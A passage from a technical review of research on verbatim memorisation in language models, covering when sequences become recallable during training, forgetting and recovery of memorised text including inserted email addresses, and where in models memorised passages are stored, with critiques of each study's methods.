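Inserting states, as in the cross-model test, has the opposite weakness, because it can miss parts that only work together. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain this with two simple circuits. In the first, either of two parts is enough to produce the output, so replacing one has no effect, but inserting one into a run that lacks both restores the output. In the second, the output needs both parts, so replacing either one breaks it, but inserting only one does not restore it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves the same limits for whole circuits, and *A Theory of Conditional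 Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) extends the case of redundant parts to any number of them. The control model's failure to produce four tokens could therefore mean that recall needs both the trigger's states and the treatment model's weights.

The objection does not apply to all of Huang and colleagues' conclusions. The control model's 25% figure is unaffected because it was measured without replacing internal states. Positive results from the replacements, including the findings about rare tokens and layer 4, also stand. If replacing a state changes the prediction, the model was using that position, whatever other cues were available.

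Even a positive result doesn't show what the model was using the position for. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an intervention tests only the difference between the two texts. A random text from the Pile may differ from the trigger in topic, style and language, and Speicher and colleagues found that recall can depend on such general information. Taking the replacement states from the opening of another English novel would better test whether recall requires a cue to this particular book.

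The negative results are weaker. A token with a low dependency score may still depend on the trigger, because the score shows only that no single trigger position was essential. Huang and colleagues also conclude that no representation of the trigger encodes the entire memorised sequence. Their replacements can't establish this, because if two positions each encoded the whole sequence, overwriting either one would change nothing. The cross-model test provides some support for the conclusion, but it has its own weakness.

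Tokens later in the sequence probably depend less on the trigger, since each recited token adds to the text the model can use instead. The size of this fall is uncertain, because the test may miss more dependencies as the number of cues grows.

Replacing all the trigger's states at once would settle much of this. Before the first layer, this amounts to swapping the whole trigger for random text and leaving the recited tokens in place. If the model still predicts the memorised token, that prediction doesn't depend on the trigger. If the prediction fails even though replacing any one state alone didn't change it, it must depend on several positions together.

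A researcher could then restore one position at a time to find any that are enough by themselves. For a 32-token trigger, this takes 33 interventions at each layer, whereas testing every combination of positions would take more than four billion. Restoring single positions would still miss cues that work only together, so Mueller suggests combining different kinds of intervention with a step-by-step search over groups.

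## When in training does a sequence become recallable, and can it fade?

A prefix that triggers a recitation from a finished model may fail on a checkpoint saved earlier in training. Since the prompt is the same, the difference must come from the weights. Experiments that insert new text at chosen points in training suggest that models memorise best late in training. But studies that take sequences a finished model can recite and trace them back through its checkpoints suggest that much of the memorisation happens very early.

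### Inserting new text at different checkpoints

Huang and colleagues inserted new sequences into the training data of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, starting at step 1,000, 10,000 or 80,000 of roughly 143,000. They repeated each sequence once in every 50,000 or 10,000 examples. They tested the smaller model after 40 copies and the larger one after 20.

Their score allowed for sequences with only one good trigger. They prompted the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from the sequence and recorded the longest run of correct tokens that followed any of them. They excluded prompts that already contained the first eight tokens of the answer.

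Later checkpoints memorised longer stretches. This may be partly because a better model can already predict more of an ordinary passage, so it has less to memorise. But later checkpoints also memorised longer stretches of the shuffled passages, where prediction helps very little, so the models seem to have become better at storing arbitrary text too. Huang and colleagues suggest that models could learn to do this from material such as web addresses and the digits of π, which have little structure to predict.

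Every run used the learning rate that Pythia had reached by step 80,000, so the comparison isolates the effect of the starting weights. In Pythia's training, the learning rate was higher at step 10,000 than at step 80,000. Huang and colleagues found that a higher rate led to more memorisation, so Pythia may have absorbed text more readily at step 10,000 than their experiment suggests. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point to evidence that models absorb text best 10–20% of the way through training. They suggest that a model has more unused capacity before then but may not yet know enough about language to use it.

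Models recall much less of a sequence after seeing only one copy. In the test where the 6.9-billion-parameter model recalled about 12 tokens, Huang and colleagues put each sequence in the first of 200 training batches and measured recall every ten steps. Recall was best 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, although the model saw no further copies. They attribute the delay to momentum, a feature of the training algorithm that spreads each batch's effect on the weights over the following steps. With the usual settings, more than 90% of that effect arrives within 25 steps, so momentum explains a peak at 25 steps better than one at 100.

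The setup also made memorisation more likely. Huang and colleagues started this test with a fresh optimiser and put the new sequence in the very first batch. They avoided fresh optimisers in their other experiments because they give the first few batches too much influence. At the same point in Pythia's real training, one copy would probably have left fewer than twelve tokens memorised.

### Tracing memorised sequences back through training

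Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, worked backwards from sequences that fully trained Pythia models can reproduce verbatim. For the one-billion-parameter model, they took 32 memorised sequences with more than five copies in the training data and 32 with five or fewer. As controls, they used 32 repeated and 32 rare sequences that the fully trained model can't reproduce. They excluded code and repetitive text.

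A group's loss is the average negative logarithm of the model's probabilities for the correct tokens, so it falls as the model's predictions improve. The loss of the frequently repeated sequences dropped below that of the control groups by step 256, and the loss of the rarer ones did so by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model's top choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences, almost twice the share in the control groups. The model learned basic grammar over the same period, so memorisation began before general learning had finished.

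Getting 80% of the tokens right is far from reciting whole sequences. The model received the correct preceding tokens before each prediction. If it had an independent 80% chance of getting each token right, it would get all 32 tokens of a suffix right about once in 1,260 attempts. The true success rate is higher because errors cluster on the hardest tokens.

To explain why the groups diverged, Eichin and colleagues split each change to the weights into its sources. These include the individual sequences in the batch and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The effect of one source on a sequence's loss is

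change in loss = −(sensitivity × size × alignment).

Sensitivity is how strongly the sequence's loss reacts to changes in the weights, and size is how far the source moves them. Alignment is 1 when the source moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and −1 when it moves them in the opposite direction. At 0, the source has no effect on the loss.

Self-alignment is the alignment between a sequence and the weight change that the sequence causes. It would be close to 1 if training moved the weights in the direction that lowered the loss fastest, but Pythia's optimiser rescales the change to each weight. Self-alignment averaged 0.3–0.4 for the frequently repeated memorised sequences, about 0.25 for the rarer ones and about 0.18 for the control groups. All else being equal, one more copy of a memorised sequence therefore did more to fix it in the weights than one more copy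 of a control sequence did.

Alignment with other data measures whether training on everything else helps or harms a sequence. For the frequently repeated sequences, it was positive up to step 128, turned negative at step 256 and kept falling until the end of training. For the other groups, it stayed near zero for most of training.

If a repeated sequence has a sensitivity of 2 and one copy moves the weights by 0.01 with an alignment of 0.3, the sequence's loss falls by 0.006. If the rest of the batch then moves the weights by 0.1 with an alignment of −0.05, the loss rises by 0.01, which more than cancels that fall. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other training data constantly overwrites these sequences and that new copies restore them. This would explain why the sequences need so many copies.

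Eichin and colleagues inferred this cycle from simulated training steps. Pythia's developers did not release the optimiser's internal state, so the researchers added each sequence to a batch at every checkpoint and calculated the change it would have caused, leaving out momentum. They did not observe a sequence's loss rising between real copies and falling again. The scores do identify weights that matter for recall, though, because setting a tiny fraction of them to zero stopped the model from recalling the sequence.

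The explanation for the rarer sequences is weaker. Eichin and colleagues argue that the model needs few copies to memorise these because other data hardly disturbs them. But other data hardly disturbs the control sequences either, and the model did not memorise those. The sampling method also guarantees part of the result, because the sample includes only sequences the finished model could recite, which excludes any rare sequence that other data had overwritten.

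Interference from other data was weaker in larger models. This fits *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), which found that larger models tend to forget less. It also found that larger models memorise faster, but the Pythia results contradict this.

An early warning would let developers remove further copies of a sensitive text before the model memorises it. At step 10,000, a simple classifier that used the loss together with the sensitivity, size and alignment scores distinguished memorised from control sequences with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 84.4% using the loss alone. But half of the sequences in this test were memorised. Huang and colleagues found that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorised only about 0.9% of a random sample of a million sequences from the Pile. If the classifier made errors at the same rate on both kinds of sequence there, only about 8% of those it flagged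 would be memorised.

### Why the two findings are compatible

The memorised sequences' early lead comes at least partly from predictability. The deduplicated Pile fills about 98 million training sequences, and Pythia trains on 1,024 of them at each step, so by step 1,000 it has seen about 1% of the data. The chance that it has seen a particular sequence by then is about 1% if the sequence has one copy, and about 5% if it has five copies scattered at random. Yet the rarer memorised sequences already had a lower average loss than the control groups. Most of them must have been easier to predict, or have had close variants that the count of exact copies missed.

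By step 10,000, the chance for a sequence with five copies is still about 42%. Some of the 80% of tokens the model got right by then must also have been predictions.

Eichin and colleagues infer that later training mostly refines and maintains existing memories instead of creating new ones. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, late checkpoints memorised new text better than early ones did, so they had not lost the ability to memorise. A simpler explanation for why few new memories form late is that few frequently repeated texts are still new to the model after step 10,000. If a text has 100 copies scattered at random through the training data, the model will have seen about ten of them by then.

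The two methods also measure different things. Inserting text shows how much a model gains from a fixed number of copies at one stage of training. Tracing sequences backwards shows the history only of sequences the model could still recite at the end of training, so it can't show how many the model memorised and then lost.

### Sequences that disappear and return

Models can forget sequences they have memorised. Leybzon and Kervadec, in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering* (2024), found that the open model OLMo had its highest memorisation rates early in training and at the very end, and its lowest midway through. It kept most of the examples it had memorised early but forgot many more as training went on. Some forgotten examples became recallable again, often going through several cycles of forgetting and recovery.

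A sequence may become recallable again simply because it reappears in the training data. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, tried to rule this out by studying text that occurs only once. They tested Pythia's one-billion-parameter model every 3,000 steps from step 10,000 to step 43,000, as well as checkpoints of Amber-7B, another open model. To avoid simple lists and patterns, they chose sequences that a compression program could shrink by less than a fifth. In a further check, they discarded sequences that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with another training example.

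They gave the model 32 tokens and compared the 64 it generated next with the original. The score was the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, so 0 is a perfect match.

The scores rose and fell between checkpoints but showed no overall trend. They didn't keep spreading apart, as they would have if each change had been an independent random step. Sequences moved towards the original text about as often as away from it, although the model never recited the vast majority of them.

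Some outputs were more than 50 edits from the original sequence at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 edits from it at some point within the next 10,000 steps. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorisation. To find out whether the step-10,000 weights already held these sequences, they added small random changes to every weight in 200 copies of the checkpoint. For each sequence, they kept the output closest to the original. These outputs' scores closely matched those from step 19,000. The same procedure could not recover sequences that the model had seen but never recited, or sequences it had not yet seen.

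An earlier version of the paper, *Uncovering Latent Memories* (2024), reports that these random changes were similar in size to the changes made by training. Duan and colleagues conclude that further training affects a memorised sequence much as random noise does.

Random changes to the weights contain no information about the text. Choosing the best of 200 outputs adds a little, because the researchers need the original text to choose, but it adds at most 7.6 bits (log₂ 200). A 64-token passage needs 64 bits even at an average of one bit per token. Most of what the altered models recovered must therefore have come from the original weights and the prefix.

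The model may have failed to recall many of these sequences because of one early mistake, and a slight change to the weights could correct both that mistake and the output after it. Duan and colleagues found that the latent sequences had much lower loss than the others, and recommend using loss to detect them.

They also tried ordinary sampling, with 200 outputs at each of four temperatures, and could not reliably recover the sequences. But 200 outputs are too few to rule out low generation probabilities. A suffix needs a probability of about 1.5% to have a 95% chance of appearing in 200 attempts. One with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would usually not appear, even though that is more than ten times the level at which Cooper and colleagues counted a 50-token Wikipedia suffix as memorised.

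It is less certain that the model learned these sequences from one exposure. One published example is an automatic Spanish message from a chat channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system. At later checkpoints, the model wrote another fluent version of the message, with an added instruction for joining the Spanish channel, so its training data probably contained the message elsewhere in different words. Another example is a website's standard disclaimer. Both examples look like the variations and templates that Huang and colleagues found, which a filter for 30 matching tokens can miss.

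The unseen control sequences don't establish what the method detects, because Duan and colleagues chose the latent sequences for being recited later and did not choose the unseen ones that way. A closer control would be unseen sequences that a later checkpoint can complete before it has trained on them. If random changes to the weights recovered those too, the method would be detecting text the model was about to become able to predict.

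### Personal data that later training brings out

Email addresses leave less room for alternative wording. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 XL further on Wikipedia text with addresses from Enron messages inserted, each exactly once. After each tenth of the training run, they gave the model 25,000 ten-token prompts taken at random from web pages and searched its outputs for the addresses.

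The model produced some addresses at the first checkpoint after seeing them (immediate memorisation) but later stopped producing some of these. Other addresses first appeared at a later checkpoint, which Borkar and colleagues call assisted memorisation. Late in training, assisted memorisation was about three times as common as immediate memorisation. The model also began producing some of the forgotten addresses again.

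Borkar and colleagues tested whether the delayed addresses would have appeared anyway by repeating the intervening training with different data, seven times for each of four addresses. The address became extractable in about 36% of these runs, so the intervening data mattered. Text with the same names seems to have made the difference. Of the 177 delayed addresses found across all their runs, 167 no longer appeared when they removed the later text containing the names in those addresses and repeated the training.

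This experiment removed the later text but kept the original address, so it shows that the later text was usually necessary, but not that the earlier exposure was. A model that has learned a company's format for email addresses and is then trained on more text about John Smith could generate his address without having memorised it. A control run with the later text but without the original address would show how often this happens.

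Similar text had a large effect even without a delay. Borkar and colleagues trained one model with a tenth of the addresses and another with all of them. The second model produced over seven times as many of the addresses that both had seen. Other training data can therefore make a memorised sequence easier to recall, as well as overwrite it.

A "forgotten" address here is only one that none of the 25,000 prompts produced, and its own training prefix might still extract it.

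### Does recent text have an advantage?

If training on other data makes a model forget what it memorised, the model should recall text seen late in training better than text seen early. According to the 2026 paper by Biderman and colleagues, the first experiments with Pythia suggested that the order of the data made no difference, but better methods later showed that it does.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that Pythia and OLMo models gave to training sequences with the order in which the models had seen them. The models gave slightly higher probabilities to sequences they had seen later. The developers had shuffled the data at random, so the later sequences were not inherently easier to predict. The correlation was typically between 0.001 and 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match, but the study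 used up to a million sequences per model, enough to rule out chance. When a Pythia model had seen the same data in a different order, its probabilities showed almost no correlation with the first model's order.

Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of OLMo's first pass through its data after another 544 billion tokens of training. The traces they detected were slight rises in the text's probability, far too small for OLMo to recite it verbatim.

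(Their test also indicates that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in Huang and colleagues' insertion experiment learned from the Pile with its duplicates, contrary to its documentation. The insertion results still stand, because the inserted passages were newer than either version.)

The way forgetting slows over time may help explain why the overall correlation is so small. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), researchers inserted new facts at early, middle and late checkpoints of OLMo. The models forgot them according to a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. If training text fades in the same way, only the most recent text will have a large advantage in recall.

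*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* (2026) reports a strong recency effect in OLMo 2 13B. Text from the cooldown, the final phase of training, was significantly more extractable than earlier text, although the model had seen it fewer times. Recency may not be the only reason, because developers usually choose different data for the cooldown. They also lower the learning rate towards zero, so later batches can overwrite less of what the model has just learned.

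The same study examined merged models, which developers make by averaging the weights of several models. Training text was often more extractable from a merged model than from any of the models that went into it. Averaging adds no training text, so this resembles Duan and colleagues' finding that a change unrelated to a sequence can make it recallable. But the merged models' loss suggested that they had memorised less. Loss is therefore not a reliable substitute for an extraction test, even though it helped to identify latent sequences in Pythia.

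In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) followed transformers through repeated passes over their training data. Memorisation appeared to depend on the patterns the models had learned to recognise. It did not build up steadily, nor did it simply favour the sequences seen most recently.

### What a failed test can and cannot show

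A failed test shows only that one checkpoint, given one prefix and one decoding rule, did not produce the text. Even that result may not be repeatable. When Eichin and colleagues retested sequences from a published list of sequences memorised by Pythia models, 10–20% were not 32-extractable. They think small numerical differences in hardware and software changed a few tokens.

The same failure can have several causes, which call for different tests.

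| Possible cause of the failure | How to check |
|---|---|
| One wrong token led the rest of the output astray | Measure the generation probability of the true suffix |
| The prefix is a poor trigger | Try prefixes from other parts of the passage |
| Recent training has disturbed recall | Test nearby checkpoints or add small random changes to the weights |
| The weights hold little or nothing specific to the sequence | Compare the suffix's probability with that from a control model that never saw the sequence |

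Comparing the model with a control that wasn't trained on the sequence gives the best evidence that the sequence is absent. If both models give the suffix about the same probability after many different prefixes, training on the sequence has probably left little that a prompt could recover. If only one prefix is tested, the model may still have memorised the sequence but need a different prompt to recall it.

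If one checkpoint fails to reproduce a sequence and a later one succeeds, the earlier weights may already have held the sequence. The model may also have learned it between the two checkpoints from a close variant, or become able to predict it without memorising it.

A researcher could use Huang and colleagues' control and treatment models to distinguish between these explanations. They would insert a sequence into the treatment model's data until the model could recite it, and then train both models on identical data without the sequence. If the treatment model stopped reciting the sequence and later started again, while the control model never recited it, the treatment model's weights must have kept something from the original exposure, because that exposure was the only difference in their training.

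## Where in the model is a memorised sequence stored?

If a model can recite a passage only because it trained on that passage, its weights must hold some information about it, but researchers disagree about where. On the localised view, recall depends on a few identifiable parts, such as one attention head or a small set of weights, so disabling them should stop the recitation without otherwise harming the model. On the distributed view, the information is spread over many layers, and the model rebuilds the passage with the same mechanisms it uses for all text. Huang and colleagues defend the distributed view, partly because of an experiment in which they transferred internal states from a model trained on the passage to a control model that wasn't. The control model could then perform much of the recall with its own weights.

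Most of the evidence comes from ablation. Researchers disable part of a model, for example by setting its weights to zero, and check what the model can no longer do. An ablation can show that recall depends on a part, but not what that part contributes.

### A head that attends to rare tokens

Stoehr and colleagues used a method called gradient attribution to search GPT-Neo 125M for the relevant parts. They ran the model on a passage and calculated the loss on its 50-token suffix. They then calculated the gradient for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. They sorted the weights into 600 groups, 50 in each of the model's 12 layers, and scored each group by its largest gradient, ignoring the sign.

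Memorised passages had smaller gradients overall, because the model already predicted them well. Their gradients were also concentrated in the lower layers, whereas those of other passages were larger in the higher layers. The parameter group that stood out was the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0). A head's value matrix determines what information the head passes on from the tokens it attends to.

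Head 2 attends mostly to rare tokens. Stoehr and colleagues ranked the 50 tokens of each prefix by how common they were in the whole collection of passages, then added up the attention each head gave to each rank. For head 2, the correlation between attention and frequency was −0.97. They suggest that the model may treat a passage as a "bag of its rare words" and use those words to look the passage up.

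They also tried to make the model unlearn 50 memorised passages by changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. For each passage, they took ten training steps that raised the loss on it and penalised changes to the model's predictions for other text. This reduced recall more than changing all the weights did and disturbed other passages less. Changing a random 0.1% of the weights did not work.

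The comparison with random weights is limited evidence of where the passage is stored. A weight with a large gradient strongly affects the loss, so changing it will disrupt recall quickly whether it holds the passage or only helps the model recognise the prefix. Stoehr and colleagues also tried swapping internal values between a memorised passage and a version with one altered token, and this method pointed to other parts of the model. They conclude that memorisation is spread across several layers, although this one head is especially involved.

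### Zeroing a few weights or a single head

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin and colleagues ranked Pythia's weights by how much changes to each one during training had lowered the loss on 64 memorised sequences, then set the top-ranked weights to zero. In the one-billion-parameter model, zeroing about 20 weights in every million, or at most 20,000 in total, stopped the model reciting the sequences. Loss on the control sequences rose by less than 0.1, so the typical probability of a correct token fell by less than 10%.

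A ranking of the weights calculated at step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, also worked on the finished model, although it required removing about ten times as many weights. The weights that matter for recall therefore seem to take on this role early.

In models with up to one billion parameters, zeroing a single attention head was enough to prevent most recitation. Eichin and colleagues zeroed one head at a time in three attention layers. Zeroing most heads made little difference, but without head 0 in the first layer (layer 0), the model could recite only six of the 64 sequences. Loss on the control sequences rose by about 0.25, equivalent to a 22% fall in the typical probability of a correct token, but the model could still write ordinary text.

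The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. Eichin and colleagues suggest that larger models have several copies of the mechanism, which could back one another up.

These ablations don't show whether the weights are specific to the sequences tested. Eichin and colleagues tested the ablation on the same 64 sequences they had used to choose the weights. If the ablation also stopped the model from reciting thousands of other memorised sequences, the weights would be part of a general mechanism for recitation. If it affected only those 64, the weights would be much better candidates for where the model stored them.

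### Pruning hundreds of heads

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed far more of the model. They gave every attention head an on-off switch, kept the weights fixed, and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then tested the pruned models on sequences the original models could reproduce. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random.

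The table shows the results for 32-token prefixes and suffixes. Perplexity is for WikiText-103, and lower is better.

| | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
| Sequences recited before pruning | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Recited after chosen pruning | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| Recited after random pruning | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |
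| Perplexity before pruning | 10.1 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Perplexity after chosen pruning | 9.2 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Perplexity after random pruning | 146.8 | 18.3 | 17.2 |

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is distributed across the attention heads, because removing either of two different sets disrupts it. The first set was important for recitation but not for Wikipedia text, which taken alone would support the localised view. When they repeated the procedure with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it selected a different set. Removing that set also suppressed recall, though less, because it contained fewer heads.

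The fall in recall also exaggerates how much the pruned models had lost, because a sequence counts as 32-extractable only if the model gets every token right. If the pruned Pythia 2.8B had got each token right 94% of the time, independently of the others, it would have recited about 14% of the sequences in full, which is roughly what it did.

Those errors may arise because pruning removed most of the model's extra confidence on memorised text, making its top choice easier to overturn. In the original Pythia 2.8B, the logit of the most probable token exceeded that of the runner-up by an average of 8.8 on memorised sequences and 2.0 on others. After pruning, the gaps were 3.6 and 1.9.

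Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tuned the switches on text from the same source as WikiText-103, so good performance on that dataset does not show that pruning was harmless in general. Their random baseline for GPT-2 XL also needs checking, because they report identical recall figures for removing 729 heads and for removing 558, which is probably a copying error.

### Signs that memorisation is spread out

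Eichin and colleagues' measurements support the distributed view better than their ablations do. When they divided the influence of training among the layers, every region of the model contributed to memorisation. The lower layers contributed most, and the MLPs contributed more than attention did. Yet most of the weights they zeroed were in attention layers. The two results are compatible if the MLPs' influence is spread over many weights and attention's is concentrated in fewer. The answer still depends heavily on whether one adds up a layer's influence or looks for its most influential weights.

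Such scores can mislead about where a sequence is stored. The input embeddings, which turn each token into its initial vector, ranked highest, but zeroing them harmed performance on the control text as fast as it harmed recall. Eichin and colleagues concluded that these high scores were a by-product of training and left the embeddings out of the main ablations.

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared 20 models from six families in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* and found no common location for memorised sequences. They disabled one attention head at a time, by replacing its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, then had the model generate each memorised sequence again. They ranked the heads by how much the model's output changed and compared the top 20% across sequences and kinds of text, such as code or legal documents.

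Overlap is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Two random lists would overlap by about 11%. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the lists for two sequences of the same kind overlapped by 68% on average, while the lists for two different kinds of text overlapped by 15%. In OLMo 3 32B, the figures were 97% and 22%. So memorised code and memorised legal text depend on largely different heads, and in most model families this separation grew with model size.

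The heads that were important for every kind of memorised text made up 1.4% of all heads in OLMo 3 32B, while the largest Pythia model had none. Chen, Han and Miyao suggest that these heads are crucial for memorisation. But they ranked heads using only memorised sequences, so the same heads may be just as important for writing ordinary text.

Important heads were distributed across layers in a similar way within each model family, but the distribution differed between families. Pythia models of different sizes had a similarity of about 0.9. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, differed most from the rest. The location of an important head in GPT-Neo is therefore a poor guide to where such heads are in other families.

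(The formula that Chen, Han and Miyao print for a head's importance counts the tokens that stay the same when they disable it, although they describe a high score as a sign of importance. The results above make sense only if the score counts the tokens that change.)

### Spread out, but partly separable

The distributed view holds that a memorised passage is spread over many weights, and that those weights are also used for ordinary language, so nobody can remove the passage without damaging the model. The first claim could be true without the second, because a passage could be spread over every layer and still occupy patterns in the weights that little else uses.

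Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found evidence of this in OLMo 2 7B. They split the model's MLP weight matrices into directions, each a pattern of change across a whole matrix, and ranked the directions by their average curvature over about 20 million tokens. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards when the weights move along a direction.

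Averaging curvature across sequences separates memorised text from the rest. Suppose all text uses one direction, with a curvature of 1, while another direction matters only to one sequence in a million, a memorised one, for which its curvature is 1,000. The second direction's average curvature is just 0.001. Directions used by single sequences therefore rank at the bottom, even though each matters greatly to its own sequence.

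The model's activity fitted this account. At one MLP in the upper half of the model, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to other text. Removing low-curvature directions suppressed recitation, even of sequences that Merullo and colleagues had not targeted. It damaged general prediction less than an earlier method that learns from a list of sequences to suppress.

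The separation was incomplete, because the edited model also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, though it could still reason logically and answer questions from a text in its prompt. Merullo and colleagues think that memorisation is probably highly distributed and hard to locate in particular components. But their edit shows that memorisation can be separated from some of the model's other abilities even if it is spread over many weights.

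### Reading the cue or storing the content

To recite a passage, a model has to do at least three things. It must read the cue, gathering enough from the prompt to identify the passage. It must find the content, using weights shaped by training on the passage to get from that identification to information about what comes next. And it must produce the content, turning this information into a high probability for the right token. In the Dursley sentence, one part of the model might carry "Dursley" forward to later positions, another might respond to the combination of names and address by making "thank" more likely, and later layers might make "thank" the most probable next token.

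An ablation that stops the model from reading the cue can end the recitation while leaving the memorised content intact. An ablation is evidence of where the content is stored only if it stops the model from finding or producing that content, because the weights that turn an identified passage into its next token must carry the information about what that token is. Even then, the model may need the ablated part to produce any text, so researchers also test control text.

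Testing a damaged model on control text does not show whether the damaged part stored the memorised sequence or only read the prompt that cues it. Exact recitation may need precise information about the prompt, whereas a fluent continuation needs only the topic and the last few words. Damage to a part that reads the prompt could therefore end recitation while barely affecting ordinary text. Eichin and colleagues found this result, but damage to a part that stores the sequence would also produce it.

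The rare-token head seems to read the cue. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that it helps build the signature the model uses to look up a passage. They measured its preference for rare tokens on their whole collection, most of which the model had not memorised, so the head attends to rare tokens whether or not the model has memorised the passage.

The same is probably true of the head in Pythia's first layer. No earlier layer has combined the tokens, so the head receives them separately and can hardly recognise a passage. Disabling it prevented recitation of nearly all the sequences in a varied sample, which would be surprising if the head stored the text of particular sequences. Eichin and colleagues compare it with simple mechanisms, such as copying from the context, that other researchers have found in models early in training.

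Attention heads can be necessary for recall without storing anything about the passage. Huang and colleagues froze a model's attention weights during training, and the model still memorised new sequences. Zeroing its early attention heads would still very likely have stopped it from reciting them, because the MLPs would no longer have received the information they had learned to respond to.

This suggests a better test than zeroing. A researcher with a control and a treatment model could replace a head or MLP in the treatment model with the control model's version. The replacement can still process ordinary text, including the prompt, but it was never trained on the inserted sequence. If the treatment model still recites the sequence, the original part held nothing essential about it, even if the model fails badly when that part is zeroed. If the recitation stops, training on the sequence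 must have changed the part in a way that recall depends on. That change might help the model recognise the trigger rather than store the sequence, but the test would at least rule out parts that do the same job for all text.

### A small trigger mechanism and a larger store

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, tried to separate the start of a recitation from its continuation. They shortened the prefixes of memorised Wikipedia passages until GPT-Neo 125M departed from the original text. This gave them pairs of nearly identical cases in which the model recited in one but not the other. They then searched for the smallest circuits that accounted for the difference, measuring size by the number of connections between the model's parts.

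A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, explained most of what made the model start reciting a memorised sequence. A circuit of 14 connections explained whether it continued. Disrupting the larger circuit also stopped recitations already under way, reducing the share of memorised tokens that the model predicted correctly from 97% to about 13%.

Both circuits were identified using Wikipedia text, but disrupting them had much the same effect on computer code and general web pages. On web pages, disrupting the 141 connections cut the share of correct memorised tokens from 90% to 5%. Restoring the same connections was far less successful at bringing memorised text back. One would expect this asymmetry if the circuits control access to memorised text, because breaking a shared mechanism for starting recitations can block all kinds of passages, but switching it on does not supply the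 words of any particular passage.

Lasy and colleagues propose that memorisation combines a compact trigger mechanism, which is easy to disrupt, with more widely spread storage, which is harder to change. If so, the localised and distributed views each describe a different part of recall. This remains a hypothesis, because the circuits came from one very small model and worked poorly when the researchers replaced internal values with zeros or averages instead of values from the carefully matched texts.

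Dentan and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the conflicting findings about location. They examined which attention weights helped their image-recognition networks classify sequences correctly. For guessed text, the useful weights were mainly in the lower layers, where attention linked the suffix to similar wording in the prefix. For recalled text, they were mainly in the top layers, where each token attended to the few tokens just before it. Dentan and colleagues also found that 54% of the passages in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset were code, and argue that the low-layer head mainly helps with predictable text of this kind.

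That cannot be the whole explanation, because Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive text and still found that the lower layers mattered most. The difference may lie in the methods. Dentan and colleagues looked for attention that distinguishes one class from the others, so their method would hardly detect a low-layer head that reads the cue in every kind of text, while ablation would detect it easily. Both results could then be correct. The lower layers would be necessary for all recitation, and the upper layers would show what is distinctive about recalled text.

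Chen, Han and Miyao likewise suggest that early layers determine which passage to recite and later layers turn this into output. They converted the internal state at each layer into token probabilities and found that the probability of a memorised token rose sharply only in the later layers. The same happened with text the models had not memorised, so the late rise mostly reflects how these models produce any text and doesn't show where memorised text is stored.

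### What more prompts would add

Research on facts shows that a single prompt can easily give a misleading picture of where something is stored. Some researchers believe that a model stores each fact in a few MLP units, called knowledge neurons. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) located these units separately for different phrasings of the same fact. For 77% of facts in Llama 3 8B, they found little overlap between the units for different phrasings, whichever of three methods they used.

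Chen, Cao and colleagues then disabled the units they had found with one phrasing. For these facts, the erasure scored 0.34 on the original phrasing and 0.04 on the others, on a scale where 1 is complete success. Disabling the units for every phrasing at once raised the score on the other phrasings to 0.40 but also more than doubled the model's perplexity. They conclude that such units are often specific to the question rather than the fact. A memorised passage is longer than a fact and its trigger may be less flexible, but the same error is possible. A researcher who uses the same prefix to find a part of the model and to test it may have found only one of the ways the model can produce the text.

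The table sets out what other prompts could show in each of the ablations.

| Intervention | Prompts to add | What it would mean if the text came back |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning 0.1% of GPT-Neo's weights | Reworded prefixes and prefixes from other parts of the passage | The tuning broke the link between one prefix and the passage |
| Zeroing about 20 weights per million in Pythia | Other prefixes for the same 64 sequences | The weights helped the model respond to the tested prefixes |
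| Zeroing one head in Pythia's first layer | Longer prefixes, including ones that run into the suffix | The model had trouble identifying the passage, and extra clues made up for it |
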